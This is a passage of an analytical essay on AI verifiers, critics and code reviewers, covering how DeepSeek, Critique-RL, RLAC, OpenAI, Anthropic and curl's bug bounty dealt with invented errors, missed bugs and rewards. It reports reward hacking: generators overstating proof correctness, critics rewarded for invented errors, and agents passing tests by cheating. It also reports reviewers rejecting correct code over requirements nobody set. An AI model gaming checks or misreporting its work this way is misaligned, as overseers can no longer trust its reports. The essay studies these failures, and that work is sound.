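Checking an objection is usually easier than finding one. In the example, the meta-verifier only has to square √2 + √3 to reject the claim about r², while the verifier has to check every step of the proof. Shao and colleagues also found that language models need fewer examples to learn meta-verification than to learn to find errors. They then trained the verifier to do both tasks.

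On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. If each analysis received one of the three grades, between 15% and 30% of them got less than full marks before the change and between 4% and 8% afterwards. A test of score accuracy alone would have rated the two verifiers equally good.

However, the meta-verifier itself produced this measurement, and training had rewarded the verifier for raising it. A false objection that the meta-verifier accepted would increase both the reward and the measured quality. Some of the rise is probably real, because the meta-verifier was trained on expert grades, but only experts grading new analyses could show how much.

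The new reward still reinforces any invented error that the meta-verifier accepts. It also does little to encourage complete reports, since meta-verification examines the issues that the verifier raised. If a proof has two fatal errors, an analysis that finds only one of them still gives the right score and justifies it, so it receives full reward. This matters little if people use only the score, but a mathematician who relied on the analysis to repair the proof would fix one error and leave the other.

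### Rewarding the generator for admitting errors

DeepSeek used the verifier's score to reward the proof generator. On hard problems the generator's first attempt often fails, and it can improve a proof only if it knows what is wrong. But when the team asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore rewarded the self-assessment too:

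0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof's score|) × quality of the self-assessment

The proof's score and the quality grade both come from the verifier. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. These are the highest rewards that the formula allows for each combination of scores:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Self-score 0 | Self-score 0.5 | Self-score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
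| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The generator earns 0.24 for a worthless proof if it assesses the proof honestly and nothing if it declares the proof correct. A better proof always earns more than a worse one with an equally accurate self-score, so the generator gains nothing by deliberately writing a bad proof and admitting that it is bad. The prompt also explains these incentives. It calls a wrong solution presented as correct the worst possible response and warns, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

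Suppose a proof is either sound or worthless, and is sound with probability p. Under these weights, calling it correct earns an average reward of p, while calling it worthless earns 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p), which is less whenever p is above 50%. The generator therefore maximises its average reward by calling a proof correct even if it estimates that the proof is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. "Sound" here means acceptable to the verifier, so if the verifier misses an error, the generator gets full marks for both the proof and the claim that it is correct.

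### Labelling proofs by repeated checks

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler, and experts needed more time to label new proofs for the verifier's training. At first DeepSeek gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses of each proof as an aid. It then automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses the proof n times, independently.
2. For each analysis that reports issues, the model carries out m rounds of meta-verification. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
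3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that the proof received, that score becomes its label. If no analysis contains a confirmed issue, the label is 1. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to experts.

Suppose n is 8, k is 2, each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a proof's only flaw, and meta-verification always confirms a real flaw. The chance that all eight analyses miss the flaw is 0.8⁸, or about a sixth, and the procedure then labels the faulty proof as sound. The chance that exactly one analysis finds it is about one in three, and the proof is then discarded or sent to an expert. The chance that at least two find it, so that the procedure correctly labels the proof as faulty, is about one in two. With 32 analyses, the chance that all miss the flaw falls below 0.1%.

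More analyses also create more opportunities for false alarms. If each analysis of a sound proof has a 1% chance of containing an invented error that meta-verification confirms, the chance that at least two do is 0.3% with eight analyses and 13% with 64. A larger n therefore needs a larger k or a stricter meta-verifier. These calculations assume that the analyses fail independently. If the verifier never notices a certain kind of error, a proof with that error will be labeled sound however many times the check is repeated, and the next verifier will learn from that label.

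In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues write that its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they do not give a rate of agreement.

### The contest proofs

The best evidence for the system comes from three contests in which experts graded the proofs: the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) and the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates.

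| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| CMO 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The IMO and CMO results would have earned gold medals, and the Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. DeepSeek used a great deal of computation to get these results. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then kept the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones that reported issues, and wrote a revised proof for every pair, or 512 revisions per round. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds, so the model could write up to 8,192 revisions for a single problem.

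The contest results show that the generator can write excellent proofs with the verifier's help, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the verifier misses an error. According to Shao and colleagues, the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and for the rest the generator "typically identifies the genuine issues" in its proofs. But only four of the 24 problems were not fully solved, and a verifier that misses 30% of faulty proofs would still have about a 24% chance of catching all four.

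Other tests used the verifier as the judge. It rated DeepSeek's generator above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area of mathematics tested, on 91 problems that DeepSeek wrote at the level of a Chinese high-school league. This comparison favours DeepSeek because only its generator had been trained to score well with this verifier. The same objection applies to a test on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, in which the generator revised its proofs up to seven times. The verifier gave the revised proofs higher scores, and the proofs that the generator had rated best scored higher still.

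Experts at DeepSeek graded the generator's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems from Google DeepMind. The generator did better than Google's gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half, but the other systems' scores came from the benchmark's creators.

### Rewards for the verdict or the repair

Other researchers have kept the simpler reward that DeepSeek found inadequate. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a programming problem and a proposed solution, and asked for a critique ending in a verdict of true or false. The reward was 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. A critique of a faulty program could therefore earn full reward even if the bug it described didn't exist.

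A critic can also miss out on this reward for a true report. Ruan and colleagues labelled a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, because some tests ran so slowly that a correct program could fail them. A program that handles most inputs but crashes on an empty list might pass 90% of the tests and so be labelled correct. A critic that described the crash and called the program faulty would then receive no reward.

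The researchers mainly wanted to make a model better at coding, and they had some success. When they replaced a fifth of the ordinary coding exercises with critique exercises, a small model averaged 47.2 on coding benchmarks, compared with 45.7 for a model trained only on coding and 44.5 for one trained only on critiques. But the trained model was little use for checking finished work. The researchers had it write ten solutions to each problem and 64 critiques of each solution, then picked the solution with the most favourable verdicts, but this did not improve its results.

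Ruan and colleagues attribute the failure to a general weakness of language models, which they think cannot reliably judge their own final answers without the reasoning that led to them. They think practice at critiquing helps while the model is still working out its answer. The reward may also be part of the cause, since the critic was rewarded for correct verdicts whether or not it had found the right bug.

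Another option is to reward the critic when its critique leads to a better answer. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, used two models on mathematics problems with known answers. An actor answered the question, a critic commented, and the actor wrote a new answer. They first tried rewards that depended only on the actor's answers. When the reward was 1 for a correct final answer, the critic became too cautious. It rarely spoiled correct answers but fixed few wrong ones. When the reward was 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, the critic pushed for changes too often and spoiled more correct answers.

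Their solution was to train the critic in two stages. In the first, it earned a reward only for judging correctly whether the actor's original answer was right. In the second, it earned 1 if the actor's new answer was correct and a further 0.2 for the right verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the critic that the first stage had produced. Leaving that penalty aside, the second-stage reward treats true and false reports like this:

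| Actor's first answer | Critique | Actor's second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Describes the real error | Still wrong | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Describes an invented error | Correct | 1.2 |
| Correct | Describes an invented error and calls the answer wrong | Still correct | 1.0 |

An invented error can therefore earn the full 1.2 if it makes the actor start again and the new attempt succeeds. A false alarm about a correct answer earns 1.0 if the actor ignores it. An accurate description of an error earns only 0.2 if the actor can't use it. This reward is reasonable if the only goal is better answers from that actor, but it is a poor guide to whether a person should believe the critique.

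The method improved the actor's answers. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, a small actor got 36.9% right by itself, 44.2% with a critic trained by imitation and 48.6% with the two-stage critic. The imitation-trained critic's verdicts were correct 66.5% of the time, compared with 82.8% for the two-stage critic. The actor reached 53.3% when Xi and colleagues supplied the correct verdicts and the critic only had to give useful feedback, so wrong verdicts were still lowering the actor's score with the two-stage critic by almost five percentage points.

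### Checking a claim against the world

Some objections can be tested without asking a model whether they are plausible. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic names one thing that is probably wrong with a generator's output, and an outside procedure checks whether it is wrong. If the procedure confirms the error, the critic scores 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise, the scores are reversed.

For short biographies, the critic picks a sentence and states the false claim in it. The procedure first checks that the claim appears in that sentence, because a critic could otherwise earn the reward by attributing an obvious falsehood to the biography. It then looks the claim up in Wikipedia. For programs, the critic supplies an input, and the procedure compares the program's output with that of a reference solution.

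The critic can still be rewarded for a false report, but only when the outside source is wrong. The training problems had no reference solutions, so another language model wrote them, and the researchers kept only those that did well on the original tests. If the critic finds an input on which the reference solution is wrong and the generator's program is right, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a bug that doesn't exist, and the generator loses its reward for correct code. An error in Wikipedia would have the same effect when the generator writes a biography.

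The generator's improvement depended on the quality of this outside check. When the researchers replaced the check's results with random ones, the generator's factual accuracy fell from 61.9% before training to 60.7%. With the real results, it rose to 81.7%. Freezing the critic raised accuracy to 82.5%, but the average number of correct facts in a biography fell from 21.6 to 17.8, because the generator had learned to avoid the frozen critic's objections by saying less.

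The trained critic's objections were too often wrong to show to readers. By the sixteenth round of training, about 60% of the facts it challenged were correct. It had to name an error in every biography, even if there was none, and the generator was making fewer errors as training went on. During training, each false alarm wasted only one lookup. *RLAC* needed about 77,000 lookups for the larger model's eight-sentence biographies, compared with about 439,000 for a method that checks every fact.

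Outside checks would help with only some objections to a proof. A computer can test the claim that a formula fails for n = 7, but not the claim that a step needs more justification. Missing justification is the kind of fault that lowers a proof's score from 1 to 0.5.

### Comparing critiques with human ones

When no outside check exists, a critique can be compared with one that a person wrote. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied models that read two answers, critique them and choose the better one. With only two choices, a model can easily be right for a bad reason. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Critiques were judged by comparison with human ones, so some may have been counted as flawed because they made valid points that the human critic didn't.

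Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language model can tell a good critique from a bad one, the task of DeepSeek's meta-verifier. They labelled 49 critiques by hand and had models judge them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 73% of the time when it judged the critiques directly, and GPT-5 mini about 49%. When the models instead compared a critique's main points with those of a human critique, they were right 92% and 86% of the time. The test was small and used everyday questions, and DeepSeek had trained its meta-verifier on expert grades, so the result does not carry over directly. But it suggests that a model without such training would be a poor substitute.

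Wang and colleagues chose a reward of 0 for the wrong choice, 1 for the right choice and up to 1 more for a critique whose main points match the human's. They measure the match with F1, which combines precision and recall. Recall alone agreed better with the hand labels when Gemini did the comparison, but they rejected it because models tended to exploit it in training. The right choice with an entirely false critique still gets 1, as it would under a reward for the choice alone, so their reward only adds an incentive to explain the choice honestly.

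Human critiques are expensive, so both this method and *EnGRICH* train an additional model to extend them to data without any. In *EnGRICH*, this model writes a list of points that a good critique should cover and then marks each as matched, missing or incorrect. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique's score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets two of four points right, omits one and misstates one scores 4/7, or 57%. Omitting the misstated point would have raised the score to 4/6, or 67%, and getting it right would have raised it to 6/7, or 86%. Attempting the point therefore raises the expected score if the model has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. The formula sets this threshold for reporting a point, without considering how errors or omissions affect a reader. The score counts only if the model also chose the better answer, because the researchers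 feared that models would exploit credit for a good critique of a wrong choice.

Only the listed points affect the score, so the same critique could add five unrelated, invented faults and still score 57%. DeepSeek's meta-verification has the opposite gap, because it checks the faults a critic reports but not those it omits. A reward for proof checking could combine the two methods, but experts would first have to list the errors in a sample of proofs, which takes much longer than scoring each proof 0, 0.5 or 1.

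## AI code reviewers in everyday use

DeepSeek's verifier wrote mostly for a training algorithm, which processes every objection, but programmers can ignore an AI reviewer or switch it off. By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, and Anthropic launched a similar product in March 2026. Both companies judge their reviewers largely by how programmers react to the comments. These reactions are a fair measure of whether people want to keep a reviewer, but they don't reliably show how many of its reports are true, and they don't measure the bugs it misses at all.

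### A reviewer that can search the project and run it

OpenAI's coding system, Codex, uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Most earlier automated reviewers received only the diff (the lines a pull request adds and removes), perhaps with a little surrounding code. This is fast, but many bugs come from how the new lines affect code elsewhere.

Suppose a function returns `None` when a search finds nothing, and a pull request makes it return an empty list instead. This could cause a bug that isn't visible in the diff, because a different file may check for `None` to decide whether to show an error message. After the change, that message would never appear. An AI reviewer with access to all the files in the project's repository can find the check by looking up every place that calls the function. It can then run the program with a search that has no results. If the message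 still appears, the reviewer doesn't report the bug. If the message doesn't appear, the reviewer can give the programmer an input that demonstrates the bug.

Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 identified many serious problems from the diff alone but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

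OpenAI gave up some recall for precision because programmers bypass a tool that is slow or raises too many false alarms. The prompt alone can shift this balance. When OpenAI asked for every possible issue, the model found more real bugs but also raised more false alarms. Asking for only the most critical and certain issues reduced both. OpenAI lets each team adjust the balance by writing its own instructions.

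The over-sensitive checks that OpenAI uses to train Codex also have better information than the reviewer that programmers see, because a training exercise can come with extra details about the task. The checker can therefore require the code to follow the instructions exactly. On a real pull request, the reviewer has to infer what the author intended, and the same strictness would produce complaints about requirements that nobody set. Trębacz and colleagues also worry that a generator trained too hard against one checker may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code. If that checker were also the reviewer, it would probably approve such code.

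The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. On pull requests written by people, 53% of the comments led to a change. More than 80% of the reactions users left on comments were positive.

### Anthropic's parallel agents

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a slower and more expensive design. When a programmer opens a pull request, several AI agents look for bugs in parallel. The agents then check the suspected bugs to filter out false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The programmer receives one summary comment and notes on the relevant lines. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25. A person still decides whether to approve the pull request.

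The filtering step resembles DeepSeek's meta-verification, except that it happens during each review and not only in training. According to Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview*, the documentation for a related command, the system independently reproduces every finding before reporting it. If reproducing a bug means making the program fail, this check is stricter than having another agent read the claim and agree with it.

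In one of Anthropic's examples, the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken the login system of a live service. The engineer who wrote the change said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem. In another, the tool reviewed a change to the encryption code of TrueNAS, a storage system, and found a bug in neighbouring code that was silently erasing stored encryption keys. The bug was older than the change, so a person who read only the new lines would probably have missed it.

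Before Anthropic introduced the tool internally, 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments. Now 54% do, and engineers mark fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect.

### What programmers' reactions can show

A code change after a comment does not prove that the comment was right. Developers often have Codex write the fix, so accepting a doubtful comment may take less effort than investigating it. They also don't act on some correct comments because the problem is minor or can wait. The invented figures below describe two reviewers that each make 100 comments.

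| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 80 | 40 |
| True reports that lead to a change | 42 | 30 |
| False alarms that lead to a change | 4 | 16 |
| All comments that lead to a change | 46 | 46 |
| Precision | 80% | 40% |

Both reviewers match OpenAI's 46%, but one is right twice as often as the other. The gap between 46% and 53% is just as hard to interpret. The reviewer may raise more false alarms about Codex's code, or people may be quicker to discard a pull request they did not write and ask for another attempt.

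Anthropic's figure of less than 1% counts only findings that engineers marked as incorrect, so it misses any incorrect ones that they ignored or changed the code to satisfy. Judging a comment correctly can also take a long time. Trębacz said in a talk that she had repeatedly thought Codex's comments on her own code were wrong, and found only after an hour's work that they were right. Engineers who read quickly can also accept a comment that is plausible but false. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer struggled to judge comments on code they did not maintain. To estimate precision, someone would have to investigate each finding in a random sample until it was clear whether the finding was correct.

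The share of pull requests that received comments rose from 16% to 54%, but a tool that raised many false alarms could produce the same rise.

These figures don't measure missed bugs, because programmers can react only to comments the reviewer makes. The reviewer leaves no comment on 640 of every 1,000 pull requests that Codex writes. The rate at which programmers change the code after a comment would be the same whether five or 200 of those 640 contained a serious bug.

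OpenAI ran one test of recall, using problems that an earlier review model had flagged and people had confirmed. It measured how many of these the newer reviewer found with different amounts of computation. Even with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. With less computation, its recall fell faster on Codex's code than on code written by people. The test included only problems that the earlier model had found, so it could not reveal a weakness that both models share.

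OpenAI also reports that fewer pull requests need a bug fix after they enter the product. This comes closer to measuring the bugs that the reviewer misses, but the company gives no numbers, and a better code generator could have had the same effect.

### Tests with known bugs

Outside researchers have measured how often AI reviewers miss bugs by tracing known bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reviewing systems on 174 such pull requests from open-source Python projects. The best systems found about a third of the bugs.

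AI judges rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer and one of the nine, as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that looked only at usefulness would have thought well of it. The judges also accepted sound style advice as useful, so the 78% includes comments that didn't report errors. Each pull request had only one bug on record, so a comment on a different real bug counted as useful but not as a known bug found.

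The first version of *CR-Bench* (2026) scored reviewers on both precision and recall, and found that review agents tend to give up one for the other. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) evaluated AI reviewers, including Codex and Claude Code, using tests built from problems that human reviewers had raised. The AI reviewers identified only about 40% of those problems.

Newer models do much better. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built 1,000 review tasks from bugs in 98 open-source projects. A reviewer got credit if any of its five most important comments described the bug. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found 47.7% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5, from July, found 71.9%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the code entered the project and 64.2% of those that people had missed. The second figure is more relevant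 to a team that already has human reviewers, because it measures what the AI could add to their work.

The same systems scored up to 25.5% lower on 800 tasks from one large company's private code. More of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project, and the code was certainly absent from the models' training data. The reviewers could run code but rarely did, and even Opus 5 did so in only 9.7% of its steps. Some reviewers accepted a misleading comment or description of the change as true.

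Large changes were harder too, which fits Anthropic's data. Its tool reports an average of 7.5 issues on changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on changes of fewer than 50. That is fewer than 7.5 issues per 1,000 lines on large changes and more than 10 on small ones. Large changes may contain more routine code, but the tool may also miss more issues in them.

In tests by Yang, He and colleagues, using several agents increased detection by 4.7% but cost 5.55 times as much. Telling one agent to explore the project more thoroughly increased detection by up to 5.8% at 1.10 times the cost. However, avoiding false alarms, which is the purpose of Anthropic's filtering step, did not improve scores in these tests.

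A reviewer may also describe a problem but still pass the code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on patches, many of them plausible but wrong. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific concern about how the code would behave but passed the patch, and in 106 it raised no concern. Someone who read the whole review might have followed up on the concern, but a system that automatically merged passed patches would have let the patch through.

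### Rejecting correct code

False alarms are easier to count when the code is known to be correct. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a description of a short program and asked whether the code met it. Each task came in a correct and a faulty version. The researchers tried three prompts. One asked only for yes or no, one also asked for an explanation, and the most detailed asked the model to explain and repair any fault it found. On HumanEval, a standard set of small Python exercises, the models rejected these shares of the correct programs:

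| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Asking for an explanation made three models worse and two slightly better, but every model rejected more correct code with the most detailed prompt than with the simplest. The stricter reviews also caught a few more bugs. GPT-4o accepted four faulty programs with the simplest prompt and none with the most detailed one, but it rejected 120 correct programs instead of 43.

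This trade looks worse at a realistic error rate. If one program in ten is faulty, about 29% of GPT-4o's rejections are right with the simple prompt and 13% with the detailed one. With the detailed prompt, a person would have to read more than seven rejections, on average, to find one real fault.

In nearly half of the mistaken rejections, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error. In another 14%, it added a requirement not in the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so a filter for nitpicks would have removed few of these false alarms. The detailed prompt may have contributed to them, because it asked for an explanation and a repair only if the answer was no.

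Jin and Chen tested mostly older models on tiny programs and did not let them run code, so the rates they report do not apply to Codex or to Anthropic's agents. Their proposed remedy, which is close to what those products do, is to run the original program and the model's repaired version on the same tests. If the original passes, the model's objection to it is probably false.

### Whether checking has become the harder job

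Trębacz and colleagues treat a reviewer that finds serious bugs with little computation as evidence that checking code can take less work than writing it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, argues that the opposite is now true for coding agents. Agents produce complicated solutions easily, and the hard part is establishing that a solution is right.

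The two claims are about different jobs, and both could be true. OpenAI measured how easily a reviewer can find a flaw. The Qwen team was writing about confirming that code does everything its user wanted, and users rarely write all of that down. A person who asks for a page that lists orders may realize only after seeing it that they want the newest first. A test, a checklist or an AI judge therefore covers only part of what the user had in mind, and a model trained against it learns to exploit what it leaves out.

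The Qwen team wants a check that works at scale, reflects what the user wants and resists a generator that tries to game it. The team argues that existing methods meet at most two of these requirements. Automatic tests scale well and are fairly hard to game, but they cover little of what people want. AI judges also scale well and cover more, but a strong generator can exploit their mistakes. Human experts cover what people want and are hard to game, but there are too few of them.

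Some tests in the team's training data were unreliable. Some checked behaviour unrelated to the task, and others expected a spelling mistake in the output, so a program that spelled the word correctly would fail. Agents also passed tests by cheating, for instance by finding the original fix online. The team added a judge to remove unsuitable tasks and a monitor to watch the agents. Dishonest solutions on three benchmarks then fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while honest ones rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of all tasks, the overall pass rate fell from about 69% to 61% even though the agent's real performance improved.

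These results are good evidence that a fixed check stops being reliable as the generator improves. They are weaker evidence that checking code is harder than writing it, because the team did not compare how much effort each takes on the same code.

### Treating a clean review as a guarantee

A reviewer with moderate recall still helps if people keep reading the code themselves. Trębacz said OpenAI had already begun to see people rely on the reviewer's thumbs-up as a sign that code was safe to deploy, though she thought the problem was not yet prominent.

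How much this matters depends on the reviewer's recall. The table below assumes that human reviewers catch half the bugs, independently of what the AI catches. With no AI reviewer, half the bugs get through.

| AI reviewer's recall | Bugs missed if people still read the code | Bugs missed if people rely on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, the best in *CR-Bench-v2* | 33% | 67% |
| 72%, Opus 5 on open-source code | 14% | 28% |

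A team that stops reading code and relies on the weaker AI reviewer misses more bugs than it did before it had the tool. If it relies on the stronger one, it misses fewer bugs than before, but twice as many as it would if people kept reading the code too.

There are signs that people are reading less of the code under review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 software repositories of AI developers and of larger organisations with AI projects. As the share of pull requests with traceable AI use grew to 17%, people wrote fewer review comments per thousand lines of code, including on pull requests with no trace of AI use. Longer or more routine changes may partly explain the decline, and the study does not show that AI reviewers caused it.

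AI reviews can also draw attention to the wrong things. Yang, He and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones. They saved no time and were no more confident in their conclusions.

### Who paid for false reports to curl

Users of Codex and Claude Code chose to have an AI reviewer and can turn it off, but the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, had no such control over the people who sent them AI-written reports. From April 2019 to the end of January 2026, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project and closed the bounty, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that it led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000 in rewards.

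In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people submitted reports that language models had made up, along with others that were less obviously wrong. Some reporters also exaggerated minor findings and argued about them at length, but would not help fix anything.

The average reward was about $1,150. If a report written with AI costs its sender $10 in time and fees, sending it is profitable on average whenever the chance of a reward is above about 1%, and the sender loses almost nothing else if the report is wrong. When the share of reports confirmed as real vulnerabilities falls from 15% to 5%, maintainers receive 19 unconfirmed reports for each real vulnerability instead of about six. If each takes two hours to assess, they spend 38 hours on unconfirmed reports per real vulnerability, up from about 11. The Internet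 Bug Bounty, a separate project, paid the rewards, but nobody paid the maintainers for those hours, and Stenberg also describes a serious mental toll.

Charging for reports would have moved some of the cost to the senders. In this example, a $50 fee would raise the break-even chance to about 5%. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds are hard to manage and a fee would deter some people with real findings. Removing the reward was simpler. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives" to make up problems. But money cannot be the whole explanation, because Ruby, Node and Rails, open-source projects that also paid bounties, saw no meaningful increase in reports. Stenberg does not know why curl was different.

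He had much less trouble with bad code contributions, because about 200 automated checks test a pull request before any maintainer looks at it. A worthless pull request therefore uses computer time instead of a maintainer's time. There was no comparable filter for vulnerability reports written in prose.

Even then, some AI-assisted reports were valuable. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes an article on the Swedish news site etn.se, which reported that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections. Engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools and human experts to find flaws that led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found.

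After the bounty closed, the invented reports largely stopped. The project moved its reporting to GitHub, found that this was a mistake, and returned to its old platform, HackerOne, in February (*curl security moves again*, 2026). Stenberg writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the change to "high quality chaos" came around March. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from that autumn, he reports that invented reports were practically gone, but that hundreds of mostly accurate ones, all written with some help from AI, had arrived within a few months.

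Ending the rewards may have discouraged careless reporters, but AI models were improving at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. The number of reports did not fall as it would be expected to if money had been the main attraction. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

Accurate reports also take time to read, and they are often hundreds of lines long. They now tend to include a working demonstration of the problem, which makes a claim easier to test and used to be difficult for reporters to produce. Even so, the curl maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and other posts, Stenberg (2026) describes the relief as almost immediate, although he could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited. Since 26 October the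 project has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities publicly so that outsiders can help assess them, although this also means attackers learn of those flaws slightly sooner.

In November, OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that curl had asked to join, reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no real security risk, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The reports' precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for code problems of any kind. Part of the difference is because the maintainers had recently become stricter about what they count as a vulnerability.

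Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider its participation if the findings remained so trivial. Yet in September a researcher at Anthropic had used the same scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl for years. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

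## Whether a second model catches what the first missed

Codex uses one model to write code and to review it, so the reviewer may overlook an error for the same reason that the generator made it. Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. Three reviewers that each independently miss 20% of errors together miss 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if half of each reviewer's misses are errors that none of the three can detect, those errors make up 10% of the total. Each reviewer then independently misses one in nine of the remaining 90%, and the three together miss 10% + 90% × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%.

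| Number of reviewers | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if half of each one's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

A shared blind spot is an error that the generator and reviewer both miss for the same reason. When reviewers miss some of the same errors, adding a second reviewer still cuts the share of errors missed almost in half, but a third lowers it by only one percentage point, and later ones barely change it.

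Real errors rarely divide neatly into those a verifier always catches and those it always misses. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, assigns each wrong answer its own probability, from 0 to 1, of being accepted by a verifier. The system returns an answer only if every verifier in a chain accepts it. In Han's main example, half of the initial answers are wrong. Each verifier accepts every correct answer and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3.

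The first check removes the errors that are easiest to catch, so later checks face harder ones. By Han's formula, the first verifier accepts 30% of the wrong answers, the second accepts 51% of those that are left, and the fifth accepts 74%. After five checks, 4.7% of the returned answers are wrong. If the verifiers were independent, it would be 0.24%, about a twentieth of that. After ten checks, the formula gives 1.8%, compared with 0.0006% for independent verifiers.

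If a tenth of the wrong answers get past every verifier, about 9% of the returned answers are wrong however long the chain. If verifiers also reject some correct answers, lengthening the chain can increase the share of returned answers that are wrong. In another of Han's examples, verifiers accept 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, yet a long enough chain returns almost nothing but wrong answers, because more wrong answers than correct ones pass nearly every check.

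Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but anyone can measure the correlation between a verifier's verdicts by running it twice on a generator's wrong answers. If the verifier accepts 30% of them in each run, 9% would pass both runs if the verdicts were independent. If 15.3% pass both, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.3. DeepSeek's repeated checks by a single verifier would be an obvious test case.

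### A fresh session or a different model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared ten ways of reviewing the same material. Claude Opus 4.6 had written ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, Claude then planted five errors in each, 150 in total, such as false facts, contradictions and missing functions. The reviewers were:

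- Claude in the session that had produced the text, reviewing it once or twice
- Claude in a fresh session, with or without the original request
- GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, also with or without the request

Each condition had 90 sessions, three for every text. A program compared the reviewer's comments with the planted errors and gave points for the same line, shared keywords and the same type of error. A comment on the right line scored enough to count as a match even if it described a different problem. The program also counted comments on real but unplanted errors as false alarms.

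The main measure was F1, or 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Song calculated all three for each session and then averaged each across sessions.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
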